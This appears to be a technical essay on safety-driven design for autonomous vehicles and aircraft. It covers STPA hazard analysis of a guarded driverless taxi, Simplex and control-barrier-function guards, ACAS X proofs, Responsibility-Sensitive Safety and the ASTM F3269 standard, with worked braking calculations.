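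*Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission* (Owens, Herring and colleagues, 2008) sets out eleven design steps in order. Engineers start with the goals of the mission, then list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could cause them, and a safety constraint for each hazard. After adding constraints from the environment and the customer, they divide the mission into functions and outline who controls what. They specify the individual elements, run validation tests and generate detailed designs and code only after a preliminary hazard analysis of this outline.

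The example of a planetary lander shows how these steps are linked. The loss is a damaged or destroyed spacecraft. The hazard is touching the surface at more than 10 metres per second, so the constraint is that the lander must never touch down faster than that. Two design decisions follow: a sensor that measures vertical speeds up to 15 metres per second, and a contingency mode that starts if the speed exceeds 10. Each item has a recorded link to the one it serves. An engineer who later proposes a cheaper sensor that reads only up to 8 metres per second can follow the links to the constraint the change would break.

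The main example is an antenna for a hypothetical mission to an icy moon. Considering hazards early led Owens and colleagues to choose an option that reduced the complicated dependence between the systems that point the spacecraft. This shows that the method can influence a design, but not that the resulting spacecraft would be safer, since no one flew the mission.

Justin Poh, a former developer of self-driving vehicles, extended the approach in two theses at MIT under Leveson's supervision. *A Top-Down, Safety-Driven Approach to Architecture Development for Complex Systems* (2022) applies it to medical evacuation flights in poor visibility, which a human pilot and an automated flight controller fly together. Poh analyzed the hazards first, used that analysis to produce requirements for the whole system, and then developed candidate architectures.

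*A Safety-Driven Framework for Developing System Architectures* (Poh, 2025) applies a fuller version to air traffic control for small passenger and cargo aircraft over cities. In one scenario from the hazard analysis, traffic control receives a warning of a possible collision but is too busy with other conflicts to deal with it. Poh derived two requirements from this scenario, that traffic control must resolve every conflict it identifies and that it must admit only as many aircraft as it can manage. These requirements led to five responsibilities, including preventing conflicts, ensuring enough capacity and managing access to the airspace.

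Poh waited until this point to decide who should do what. In one option, a central system reroutes aircraft to prevent conflicts, while in the other the aircraft reroute themselves. Poh repeated the hazard analysis on both and compared how well each copes with several conflicts at once, how quickly it responds in crowded airspace and how vulnerable it is to communication errors. Similarly, engineers designing a taxi would first establish that something must keep it slow enough to stop within the distance it can see. They would then decide whether to give that duty to the AI controller, a guard or a mechanical speed limiter.

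The order from hazards to architecture is not strict. In the scheme of Owens and colleagues, an outline of who controls what comes before the STPA, and that outline is already a rough architecture. The work is also iterative. *A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures* (Poh, 2025) introduces a second round of analysis with the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, in which a crew received conflicting instructions from a human controller and an onboard collision-avoidance system. The second round examines what happens when traffic control and the aircraft share the duty of avoiding collisions. In a taxi with an AI controller and a guard, the two share that duty in a similar way.

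### STPA on a driverless taxi with a guard

In the four steps of STPA, analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions and then work out what could cause them. Suppose a city taxi has an AI controller and a guard that can take over and either brake to a stop or pull over.

The losses in the first step are death or injury and damage to property. Leveson and Thomas advise stating hazards as conditions of the whole system and listing no more than about seven to ten. "Brake failure" does not qualify, because it is only one possible cause of the taxi coming too close to something. A short list for the taxi might be:

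- H1: The distance between the taxi and a person, vehicle or object falls below a set minimum.
- H2: The taxi is stationary in a place where it endangers or blocks other traffic.
- H3: The taxi moves while someone is getting in or out, or is touching it.

Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, for example that the taxi must not stop where it endangers others. Other constraints apply when prevention fails. If the taxi comes too close to something, it must detect this and act to prevent or reduce the harm. None of these constraints specifies a guard, because naming a solution this early could lead designers to overlook a better one.

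The second step is to draw a diagram of the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Remote staff are at the top and can advise the taxi. Below them are the AI controller and the guard, and at the bottom are the brakes, steering and motor. The diagram can already reveal problems. The AI controller and the guard can both command the brakes, so something has to settle conflicts between them. Remote staff may also get no feedback about whether the guard has taken over, so they could advise the taxi to drive on while the guard is stopping it.

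In the third step, analysts examine every control action. An action can be unsafe because a controller does not give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. The table applies these categories to the guard's takeover. Some actions can also have the wrong size or direction, so the table has a row for that.

| The takeover is... | Example | Hazard |
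|---|---|---|
| Not given | The AI controller's path leads too close to a cyclist, and the guard leaves it in control. | H1 |
| Given when harmful | The road ahead is clear and a lorry is following closely, and the guard brakes hard. | H1 |
| Given with the wrong force or direction | The guard brakes too gently to stop before a pedestrian, or swerves towards a cyclist. | H1 |
| Given too early | There is an obstacle beyond a level crossing, and the guard stops the taxi on the rails. | H2 |
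| Given too late | The taxi has already left its safe envelope, so braking cannot prevent a collision. | H1 |
| Stopped too soon | The guard returns control while a pedestrian is still in front of the taxi. | H1 |
| Held too long | The guard continues to pull over after the taxi has hit someone who is still touching it. | H3 |

If the guard does not take over, takes over too late or gives control back too soon, the taxi is about as safe as it would have been without a guard, provided that nobody accepted a less careful AI controller because of the guard. The other entries include dangers that the guard itself creates. Without the guard, the taxi would not have braked in front of the lorry, stopped on the rails or kept pulling over with someone against its side.

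Leveson and Thomas would keep the first row even though the taxi also has conventional emergency braking. STPA assumes the worst case, in which another safeguard may not work or may not suit the situation, and engineers would want the guard to act correctly in any case. This rule stops engineers from using one layer to excuse another's mistakes, but it also makes the list longer and gives no credit for a layer that works nearly every time.

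The fourth step is to identify why each unsafe action might happen. The guard could return control too soon because its processor fails, its rule for ending a takeover is wrong, another controller sends it a bad command, or its model of the world is wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe how the last of these might happen in an aircraft's automatic brakes. While the anti-skid function is working, the wheel-speed signal may briefly fall to zero, so the brake computer registers the aircraft as stationary and stops braking, although the aircraft is still moving along the runway. A taxi on ice could have the same problem. Its wheels lock, the sensors correctly report that they are not turning, and the guard ends the takeover while the taxi is still sliding towards a pedestrian.

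Analysts must also consider cases in which the guard gives the right command but the system doesn't carry it out properly. The brakes might respond slowly, or the brake software might prioritize the most recent command, which could be the AI controller's.

To address these scenarios, the guard needs a speed measurement that does not come from the wheels, such as one from an inertial sensor. A single component must decide whose brake command takes effect. The guard also needs a map of places where it must not stop, a view of the traffic behind and some way to detect that a person is touching the taxi. Each addition removes a danger that the guard creates but makes the guard more complicated. The argument for layers depends on the guard being much simpler than the AI controller, and part of that simplicity came from leaving these hazards out. A fair comparison of the two approaches has to include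 all the parts the guard needs.

STPA treats the AI controller like any other controller and does not require analysts to explain its weights. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, compiled prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI. They stress that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. Their study covers one simple arrangement of controller and controlled process, and excludes systems with several AI agents or self-modifying controllers.

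### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios they found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. The older methods include fault tree analysis, in which analysts work backwards from an accident through combinations of failures, and HAZOP, in which they consider what would happen if a quantity such as flow or temperature deviated from its intended value. Leveson and Thomas also say that STPA took much less time and money. They give no figures for these claims, and they are hardly neutral, since Leveson developed STPA and Thomas teaches it.

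A blind test provides better evidence because it removes the advantage of hindsight. Analysts study a system that has already had an accident they don't know about, and the organisers check which methods would have predicted it. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists one such study, by the US-based Electric Power Research Institute, on a high-pressure coolant injection system. According to Leveson and Thomas, in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not heard about. However, one accident per system is a small sample, and a more skilled team could get better results with a worse method.

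Aviation authorities have also examined STPA. MIT's list of publications on the method describes a 2024 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration and Thomas. Experts from the American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA learned STPA in workshops, applied it to real systems and compared it with current approaches and with recent accidents, including those of the 737 MAX. They found both benefits and limitations. Their involvement makes the assessment less dependent on MIT, although Thomas co-wrote the report and, with three others, a blind comparison of STPA with HAZOP. Because the causes of the 737 MAX crashes were already known, explaining them with STPA is weaker evidence than a blind test.

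Poh gives numbers for a narrower question, the comparison of central and decentralised traffic control. The framework produced 19 benefits and drawbacks, while two earlier publications contained 9. The largest difference was in feedback and other incoming information, where the framework produced five points and the publications had none. Both had three points on the path from a command to its effect. Poh did the counting, and a trivial drawback counts as much as a fatal one. The earlier publications also may not have been intended to list every difference. The result suggests that STPA directs attention to information that a controller lacks, which was also the problem in the taxi example.

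All these studies measure what analysts find on paper. To learn whether STPA prevents accidents, researchers would have to compare similar systems developed with and without it, over enough use for accidents to occur.

### Completeness, probability and skill

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". This is plausible, because any action is either given or not, and if given, it can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim covers only the types, so an analyst who never thinks of level crossings can fill in every row of the table of unsafe control actions and still miss the taxi on the rails. Owens and colleagues leave engineers to judge when a design is "safe and complete enough".

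Defenders can reply that no other method has a test of completeness either, and that a guard depends just as much on a list of hazards. In a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Thomas conceded that engineers had applied STPA without rigorous procedures, and gave it a formal mathematical structure and a systematic procedure. This makes it easier to check that analysts have considered every combination of the conditions they listed, but it cannot identify conditions they left out.

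A second objection is that STPA produces no probabilities, while regulators set numerical targets for catastrophic failures. Leveson and Thomas answer that probability calculations assume random failures, and that software and people do not fail randomly. A missing requirement, unlike a worn bearing, has no failure rate. As a compromise, Rejzek (2015) suggests arranging STPA's scenarios in a fault tree so that engineers could, in principle, assign probabilities to them.

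The reply is sound for design mistakes, but it does not help with some of the choices in the taxi example. The table implies the guard must take over whenever the path is dangerous and must not brake hard when the road is clear. With imperfect perception, no guard can always do both. If engineers make it more sensitive, it will miss fewer pedestrians but brake needlessly in front of more lorries. They cannot choose a sensible setting without estimating how often each situation occurs, how often the guard would be wrong and how bad the result would be. STPA reveals this trade-off, but engineers need other methods to resolve it.

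The results also depend on who does the analysis. Thomas (2024) writes that, as with most techniques, people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient, and describes a newer way of building scenarios that users have tested for eight years. Several teams could check this dependence directly by analysing the same system separately and comparing their lists. The National Academies committee recommends something similar for requirements, and considers good agreement between independent teams an important sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is reassuring only if the teams have different backgrounds, since people with the same training may overlook the same hazard.

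### Leveson's own layers

Safety-driven design also uses abstraction layers. *Design and Assurance of Control Software* (Leveson, 2025) lists hierarchical abstraction as one of five ways to deal with complexity, along with separating concerns, restricting what each part can see, keeping the design simple and making decisions in the right order. STPA also relies on abstraction. Analysts may begin with "the flight crew" as one controller and "climb" as one command, and add individual pilots, switches and levers later.

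Bloomfield and Rushby want better hazard analysis too, so the two camps disagree mainly about what should determine the layers. An engineer who starts from the Simplex architecture has already chosen the main parts and uses hazard analysis to set the limits. An engineer who starts from hazards may choose the same parts, but may also choose a lower top speed, a fenced route or a door that locks the brakes while it is open. Such a door prevents the taxi from driving away from a boarding passenger, whatever the AI controller or the guard commands.

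### What standards require before the design

Safety standards already place much of the hazard analysis early in development. According to the National Academies committee, engineers of safety-critical systems usually identify hazards, assess the risks, develop ways to reduce them and write safety requirements before they design the system. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, follows this pattern. Manufacturers first define the function they want to build, then rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. They use the ratings to set safety goals and derive requirements from those goals. Engineers assign the requirements to parts of an outline architecture before they work out the technical design.

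ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A perception network that works as trained but overlooks a pedestrian in glare does not fit this definition well. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases, in which the intended function is inadequate although nothing has broken. Its process starts from a specification and an initial design. Engineers then identify the hazards, look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and change the design if the risk is too high. The architecture may therefore be fairly developed before this analysis begins, whereas Leveson would like the analysis to start earlier.

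ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts these ideas to AI in road vehicles. Developers derive an AI component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, and these requirements also cover the training and test data. Developers therefore cannot certify a steering network before choosing the vehicle it will control.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), instead centres on a safety case, a structured argument that must support every claim with evidence and reasoning. The safety case has to cover hazards and design decisions, but the standard does not prescribe the order of those decisions. A company could start with a guard and then argue that it is sufficient, if the argument withstands scrutiny.

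None of these standards requires STPA. Manufacturers can satisfy them with methods used mainly to find failures, so an early hazard analysis does not guarantee that anyone has looked for harmful interactions between working parts.

### Requirements for a component that learns from examples

Deriving a constraint is useful only if engineers can tell whether a component satisfies it, and machine learning makes this difficult. An engineer can write that the guard must take over before the taxi gets too close to a pedestrian, but cannot define a pedestrian exactly in terms of camera pixels. According to the National Academies committee, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete.

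The committee proposes letting scenarios determine the data. Engineers divide the operational design domain into situations, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and decide how much training data the component needs for each and how varied that data must be. They set lower error limits where mistakes would do more harm. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a network can do badly in rare situations if it does well in common ones. With separate limits for each scenario, a taxi's excellent performance on empty roads could not offset failures to detect wheelchair users.

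The committee also wants each learned component to report its uncertainty accurately. If a network gives a 99 percent probability that a pedestrian will go to one of several places, the pedestrian should go to one of them 99 percent of the time. The rest of the system can then respond sensibly to uncertainty. If the taxi cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it might slow down and approach until the cameras get a better view, which is gentler than an emergency stop and safer than ignoring the object.

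Each component should also have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training, and the vehicle needs a way to detect that it has left its operational design domain. These protective layers have the weakness they are meant to guard against, since a domain detector that uses learned vision to recognise fog will sometimes miss it. The committee finds that such detectors are valid only under assumptions about future inputs that nobody can check before deployment. It concludes that current learned components do not meet safety-critical standards and that developers must redesign them to maintain verified accuracy throughout the domain. This goes further than the argument for guards, under which the AI controller could remain untrusted.

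Since some hazards will appear only in use, the committee calls for a continuing process in which operators detect new kinds of objects and situations, collect data on them and retrain the system. Poh's doctoral thesis proposes a similar process for design decisions, in which engineers record the assumptions behind each decision and check, during development and in service, that they still hold. The taxi's guard, for example, is designed for an assumed level of tyre grip, which determines how early it must brake and can change overnight with a frost.

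## What mathematical proofs about guarded controllers establish

Once engineers assume a level of tyre grip, they can calculate how early the taxi's guard must brake and prove that braking then will always be enough. Such proofs are the best evidence that a guard can cover a listed hazard whatever the AI controller does, but they apply to a particular road or aircraft only if their assumptions are true there.

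### The Simplex argument

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed the Simplex architecture. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with an example in which engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that they have verified. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or misses its deadline, the slow one sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

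Controllers are harder to guard because often nobody can check whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the command leaves the machine in a state from which the simple controller can recover. The guard rejects any command that might not and allows all others, even though some may be incorrect. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

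The proof needs a safe envelope *E* that meets three conditions:

1. No state in *E* is harmful, and the machine starts in *E*.
2. From any state in *E*, the fallback keeps the machine in *E*.
3. At each check, the guard accepts the AI controller's command only if the machine is certain to stay in *E* until the fallback could next take over. Otherwise the fallback acts now.

Suppose the machine is in *E* at one check. If the guard accepts the command, the switching rule ensures that the machine is still in *E* at the next check. If the guard rejects it, the fallback keeps the machine in *E*. Since the machine started in *E*, it never leaves. This holds however the AI controller chooses its commands, even if it is a badly trained network or a malicious one, provided that it can affect the machine only through commands that the guard checks.

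The condition on the fallback is demanding because it must hold indefinitely. A parked car can stay where it is, but a drone can hover only until its battery runs down. Engineers must therefore include the drone's remaining charge in the state and reserve enough to land.

Bansal and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a guard that lets the learned planner revise a rejected action. The guard sends the planner the constraints that the action broke, and the planner proposes a new one. If the new action also fails the check, the guard substitutes its own. The theorem is that every action the vehicle carries out satisfies the safety constraints. It assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, that the guard always has a safe action that leads to a state where another safe action is available, and that the guard's software is operating in the conditions it was designed for.

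This theorem covers only one action at a time. For a whole journey to be safe, each approved action must also leave the car able to stop safely. A constraint that only forbade hitting something in the next tenth of a second would let the planner accelerate towards a wall until it was too late to stop. The constraints therefore have to describe the whole safe envelope, which is usually the hardest part to work out.

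The guard must also run as designed. Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complicated software cannot corrupt the guard or the fallback, both run on time, and both keep working despite the faults designers have planned for. Partitions can help. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put the neural network in one virtual machine and the sensors, monitor and fallback in another, on the same chip. If the network answers too late, the monitor can switch to the fallback.

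### A braking example

Suppose a taxi is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The AI controller can accelerate the taxi at up to 3 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the guard's decision to brake. Engineers have assured that the brakes can slow the taxi at 6 m/s² or more.

In the worst case, the AI controller accelerates as hard as it can during the delay. The taxi then covers 15 × 0.3 + ½ × 3 × 0.3² = 4.6 metres and reaches 15.9 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 15.9² / (2 × 6) = 21.1 metres. The guard must therefore act when the obstacle is 25.7 metres away. If the AI controller were guaranteed not to accelerate during the delay, 23.3 metres would be enough, which is about 2.5 metres less.

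Suppose the road is wet and allows braking at only 4 m/s². The guard acts at 25.7 metres, and the taxi still has 21.1 metres left when the brakes take effect. Its speed at the obstacle is √(15.9² − 2 × 4 × 21.1), or about 9 m/s (33 km/h). To stop in time, the guard would have had to act at 36.2 metres. The proof was valid and the guard followed its rule exactly, but the proof assumed stronger braking than the wet road allowed.

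If engineers assumed a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² everywhere, the guard would intervene more than 10 metres too early on dry roads and too late on ice. At 1 m/s² the required distance is 131 metres, and the taxi would be useless in a city if the guard always enforced it.

### Envelopes that depend on the context

A guard could instead change its envelope with the conditions. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for a small delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. The relevant condition is how sharply the path bends, so they divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, they calculated in advance the positions and headings from which the fallback can bring the robot back without exceeding the limit. The calculations took about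 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback.

As the robot drives, it estimates which curvatures lie ahead and accepts only states that are safe for all of them. On a gentle bend it can ignore the sharpest curves, so it accepts more states and the AI controller keeps control for longer. The robot also has two fallbacks, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one that usually recovers sooner. The guard accepts an action if either fallback could recover from the resulting state.

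The guarantee depends on knowing the curvature for as long as a recovery might take. Jäger and colleagues estimate it by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. On the physical robot they used many points, which smooths out noise but can underestimate a sudden bend. The mathematics also has a gap. They calculated a safe region for each range of curvature separately and took the overlap when several ranges might apply, which does not obviously cover a path that changes from one range to another during a recovery.

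The equations also left out wheel slip and motor delays. The robot stayed within its limit in simulations that used the same equations as the proof. But when the guard looked only one step ahead, as the theory allowed, the physical robot exceeded the limit in every configuration. Looking further ahead fixed this, but Jäger and colleagues found the necessary distance by experiment, not by proof. A taxi that adapted its envelope to tyre grip would need a reliable estimate of that grip before it had to brake hard.

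### Control barrier functions

A Simplex guard either accepts a command or hands control to the fallback. Another kind of guard changes the command only as much as safety requires. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls it an active set invariance filter. Its usual mathematical basis is the control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace back to a theorem from the 1940s. At every state *x*, there must be an available command *u* for which

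∇*h*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *x* is the state of the machine, such as its speed and its distance from an obstacle.
- *u* is the command, chosen from those the machine can carry out.
- *f*(*x*) is how the state changes without a command, and *g*(*x*)*u* is the change that the command adds.
- *h*(*x*) is a smooth function that is positive inside the safe envelope, zero at its edge and negative outside.
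- ∇*h*(*x*) is the gradient of *h*, which measures how *h* responds to small changes in the state. The whole left side is therefore the rate at which *h* changes over time.
- α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. It determines how fast the machine may approach the edge.

The condition lets *h* fall quickly well inside the envelope, where *h* is large, but does not let it fall at all at the edge, where *h* is zero.

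For the taxi, a suitable choice is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *b* the assured braking. *h* is then the distance left after a full stop. If α(*h*) is *h* per second and there is no delay, the condition limits the taxi's acceleration to *b*(*h*/*v* − 1). At 15 m/s with 6 m/s² of braking, the AI controller can still accelerate at up to 3 m/s² when the obstacle is 41 metres away. At 34 metres it can at most hold its speed, and at 19 metres it must brake fully. A steeper α would make the guard intervene later and more sharply.

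At each moment, the guard chooses the acceptable command closest to the one the AI controller proposed. This is usually a quick calculation because the condition is linear in *u*. Ames and colleagues prove that the machine then never leaves the envelope, provided that the equations describe the machine correctly, the gradient of *h* is not zero at the edge, and the resulting commands vary smoothly enough with the state. The proof also assumes that the guard has the machine's actual state and acts continuously, whereas a real computer acts at intervals. Ames and colleagues also prove that if some sufficiently smooth controller can keep the machine inside a closed and bounded envelope, *h* satisfies the condition there. The method therefore applies to every envelope of this kind that such a controller can maintain.

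Ames and colleagues add that if noise or a modelling error pushes the machine slightly outside the envelope, the guard will bring it back, provided the condition also holds there. It does not hold there for the taxi, because once the car is too close to stop, no command can restore the missing distance. Jäger and colleagues write that finding a valid *h* for a complicated machine with limited commands is still an open problem. They add that the calculation may have no solution when constraints conflict, and that near the edge the guard may switch on and off rapidly and wear out the motors.

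### A contract between a planner and a tracking layer

Planning a route with a full model of a vehicle is slow, so many planners treat the vehicle as a point that can turn or stop instantly. A tracking layer below the planner then makes the real vehicle follow the point. This tracking layer is an abstraction layer, and it can support a safety proof if the two layers have a contract that states what each may assume and must guarantee.

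The tracking layer guarantees that the vehicle stays within a distance ε of the planned point, and the planner guarantees that this point stays more than ε from every obstacle, so the vehicle cannot reach an obstacle. (If the vehicle is too large to treat as a point, engineers add its radius to the planner's distance.) FaSTrack, a framework that Sylvia Herbert and colleagues published in 2017, calculates ε in advance by treating tracking as a game. The planner's moves and the wind act to increase the distance between the vehicle and the planned point, while the tracking controller acts to reduce it. ε is the largest distance that the planner's moves and the wind can force despite the controller.

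A simpler plan needs a larger bound on how far the vehicle can stray from it. If the planner can stop the planned point instantly, a vehicle travelling at *v* m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² will overshoot the point by at least *v*²/12 metres. This is 0.75 metres at 3 m/s but almost 19 metres at 15 m/s, so a planner that ignores braking would have to keep a fast car impractically far from obstacles.

The contract no longer holds if one of its assumptions is false. The wind may be stronger than the game allowed, or wet tyres may reduce the braking to 4 m/s², which increases the overshoot at 15 m/s to 28 metres. The planner can also break the contract by replacing the path with one that starts somewhere else, since the point then jumps away from the vehicle. The information passed between the layers can also be wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* gives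 the example of software converting a planned action into the wrong physical coordinates. The vehicle can then follow the wrong path even though the message has the right format and each layer meets its own specification.

A contract also makes updates easier. If engineers retrain the planner and show that it still meets the same obligations, they do not need to prove the tracking layer's bound again. The same work recommends contracts for systems that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots. It suggests that each message between layers include its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is valid, so that the next layer can detect when to stop relying on it.

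### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known proofs for a real system concern ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to prevent mid-air collisions. It advises pilots to change their vertical speed, for example by climbing. The advice comes from a table too large to verify directly. It has 29,212,664 regions in five dimensions, which produce at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). Researchers therefore worked out from the physics when an advisory is safe, and compared the result with the table.

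*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the central theorem. The collision-avoidance system repeats a cycle in which it either keeps the current advisory or issues a new one that passes a safety test, the pilot adjusts the aircraft's acceleration, and both aircraft move. If the first advisory is safe and some basic conditions hold, the aircraft will not collide, however many cycles occur. The test works like the guard's switching rule, and the pilot is the fallback. The models also include assumptions about the pilot, such as reaction time, so the theorem does not cover a pilot who responds too late or too gently.

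In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared the theorem with the then-current version of ACAS X and found cases where the two disagreed. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that ACAS X would have caused a collision, because the basic form of the theorem counts an advisory as safe only if the pilots would never need another one, while the real system can correct itself a few seconds later. The comparison still gave engineers particular advisories to examine, which would have been hard to find by testing half a trillion cases.

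The models behind proofs can also become more realistic. Earlier models severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre. The 2021 work treats the encounter as a game in which the two aircraft make independent decisions, so the other pilot may turn unexpectedly. The result is still about the calculated regions, so it applies to an aircraft only if the installed table keeps its advice inside them.

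### Checking the premises while the system runs

A monitor can also check whether the real machine behaves like the model in the proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and ACAS X among the systems that researchers have verified with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about software and physical motion together. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives a monitor from a model verified this way. The monitor compares successive measurements and raises an alarm if the model could not have produced the change between them. The derivation comes with its own proof, so if the monitor has raised no alarm and the measurements are accurate, the safety theorem applies to the machine's behavior so far. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method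 to systems that sensors can observe only in part.

In the braking example, such a monitor would detect the wet road soon after the brakes took effect, because the taxi would be slowing by 4 m/s each second instead of 6. By then the taxi would need almost 32 metres to stop but have only 21. The alarm could still trigger a swerve or warn other taxis, but it would come too late to make the original guarantee true. Engineers would need to test the assumption earlier, for instance by measuring tyre grip during ordinary gentle braking, though that reveals less about the maximum.

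### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The braking calculation is a special case of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. One rule gives the smallest safe distance behind another car:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, ρ its reaction time, *a* its maximum acceleration during that time, and *b* its minimum braking deceleration afterwards. The car in front has speed *w* and brakes at no more than *B*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. With the taxi's figures and a stationary obstacle, the safe distance is 25.7 metres. If the obstacle is a car also travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s², the distance falls to 11.6 metres.

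Other rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places where something may be hidden from view. When a car gets too close to another, it must respond in a prescribed way, for example by braking at *b* or harder. The main theorem is that no collisions will happen if every car follows the rules. If other cars break the rules, a car that follows them can still be in a collision, but it will not be at fault.

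The theorem assumes that the car perceives others correctly and that the stated limits on braking and acceleration hold. A car in front that crashes into a wall breaks the braking assumption, because it stops much faster than any brakes could stop it. If the taxi is following 11.6 metres behind, it hits the wreck at about 13 m/s. The rules can assign responsibility for this crash to the driver in front, but that does not protect the taxi's passengers. A larger value of *B* would protect them, but it would also leave gaps that other drivers will move into.

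### What the ASTM standard accepts for aircraft

The standards body ASTM International has turned the idea of a guarded controller into requirements. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, is mainly for drones. It allows an aircraft to use a "complex function" that has not gone through the usual aerospace assurance, such as a neural network, a commercial product without available source code, or a human pilot. One of its examples is a system fitted to F-16 fighters that takes control from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent and returns it once the aircraft is clear.

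In exchange, designers must assure everything around the complex function: the part that checks incoming data, the monitor, the switch and the fallback. They must set limits the aircraft may never exceed, and an earlier threshold at which the fallback takes over. They must also account for every delay between a sensor reading and the end of the recovery. After certification, they can update the complex function with few changes to the approval.

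The standard defines coverage as the set of states in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one fallback can deal with it. Designers must prevent use of the system outside this set. The set can consist of separate pieces, and an aircraft that has to fly from one piece to another would be unprotected on the way.

Under F3269, designers who use a guard must still analyse the whole aircraft. A safety assessment determines how rigorously they must assure the protective layers, and they should not use those layers to make up for a badly designed complex function. The standard therefore supports the claim that a guard can replace the usual assurance of an AI controller, but not the stronger claim that it can replace hazard analysis.

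Complying with the standard also does not give a drone permission to fly. When ASTM wrote this edition, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explain the reasons for the revision, include engineers from the FAA and Boeing. The FAA engineers' involvement suggests that the regulator is interested, but it does not amount to accepting the standard.

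### Where the premises fail

The easiest errors to describe are about physics, such as failing to account for wet roads or damage to the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine moves, so a Simplex design made for the intact machine may no longer work. A taxi that has lost one brake has a smaller safe envelope than the one its guard was designed for. Sometimes engineers cannot write suitable equations. Nesti and colleagues calculated an envelope for a laboratory pendulum, but a rover's equations would have had to include every dangerous situation it might meet, so they used an envelope that only limits speed and distance from obstacles. Such limits may be sensible, but they do not come with the same proof.

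Perception is harder, because the guard may have no sign that anything is wrong. Proofs can handle measurement errors of a known size. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts barrier functions to this problem, and in the braking example, if a distance reading may be wrong by 2 metres, the guard must act 2 metres earlier. But no such margin covers a pedestrian who is missing from the local model, or a bus that the model shows moving away, as in the Cruise collision. The data checks in F3269 have the same limitation. They can reject a compass reading of 400 degrees, but a false report of an empty road can pass every check of format and range.

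Bansal and colleagues get around part of this problem with a conventional lidar algorithm whose detection range they can prove. It is certain to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases linearly with distance. The detection range then determines the maximum safe speed. If the algorithm is certain to detect a given kind of object only within 20 metres, the taxi in the braking example must not exceed 12.9 m/s. The guarantee covers the presence of an obstacle, but not its type or future movement. Bansal and colleagues also let the guard use learned lane detection, because its output does not depend on the learned obstacle detector. Mistakes therefore can't pass from one to the other, but glare could still affect both.

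A proof also cannot cover a hazard that nobody wrote down. The ACAS X theorem rules out collisions between the two aircraft in the model, but not a descent into a mountain. Requirements can also be too vague to prove. An instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone specifies the weather, the speeds and the exceptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls the lack of precise requirements a "specification bottleneck" and proposes that foundation models draft formal requirements from regulations and accident reports, for separate tools and people to check. A tool can confirm that a requirement is consistent and that the guard satisfies it, but people who know the roads have to judge whether the requirement omits an important exception.

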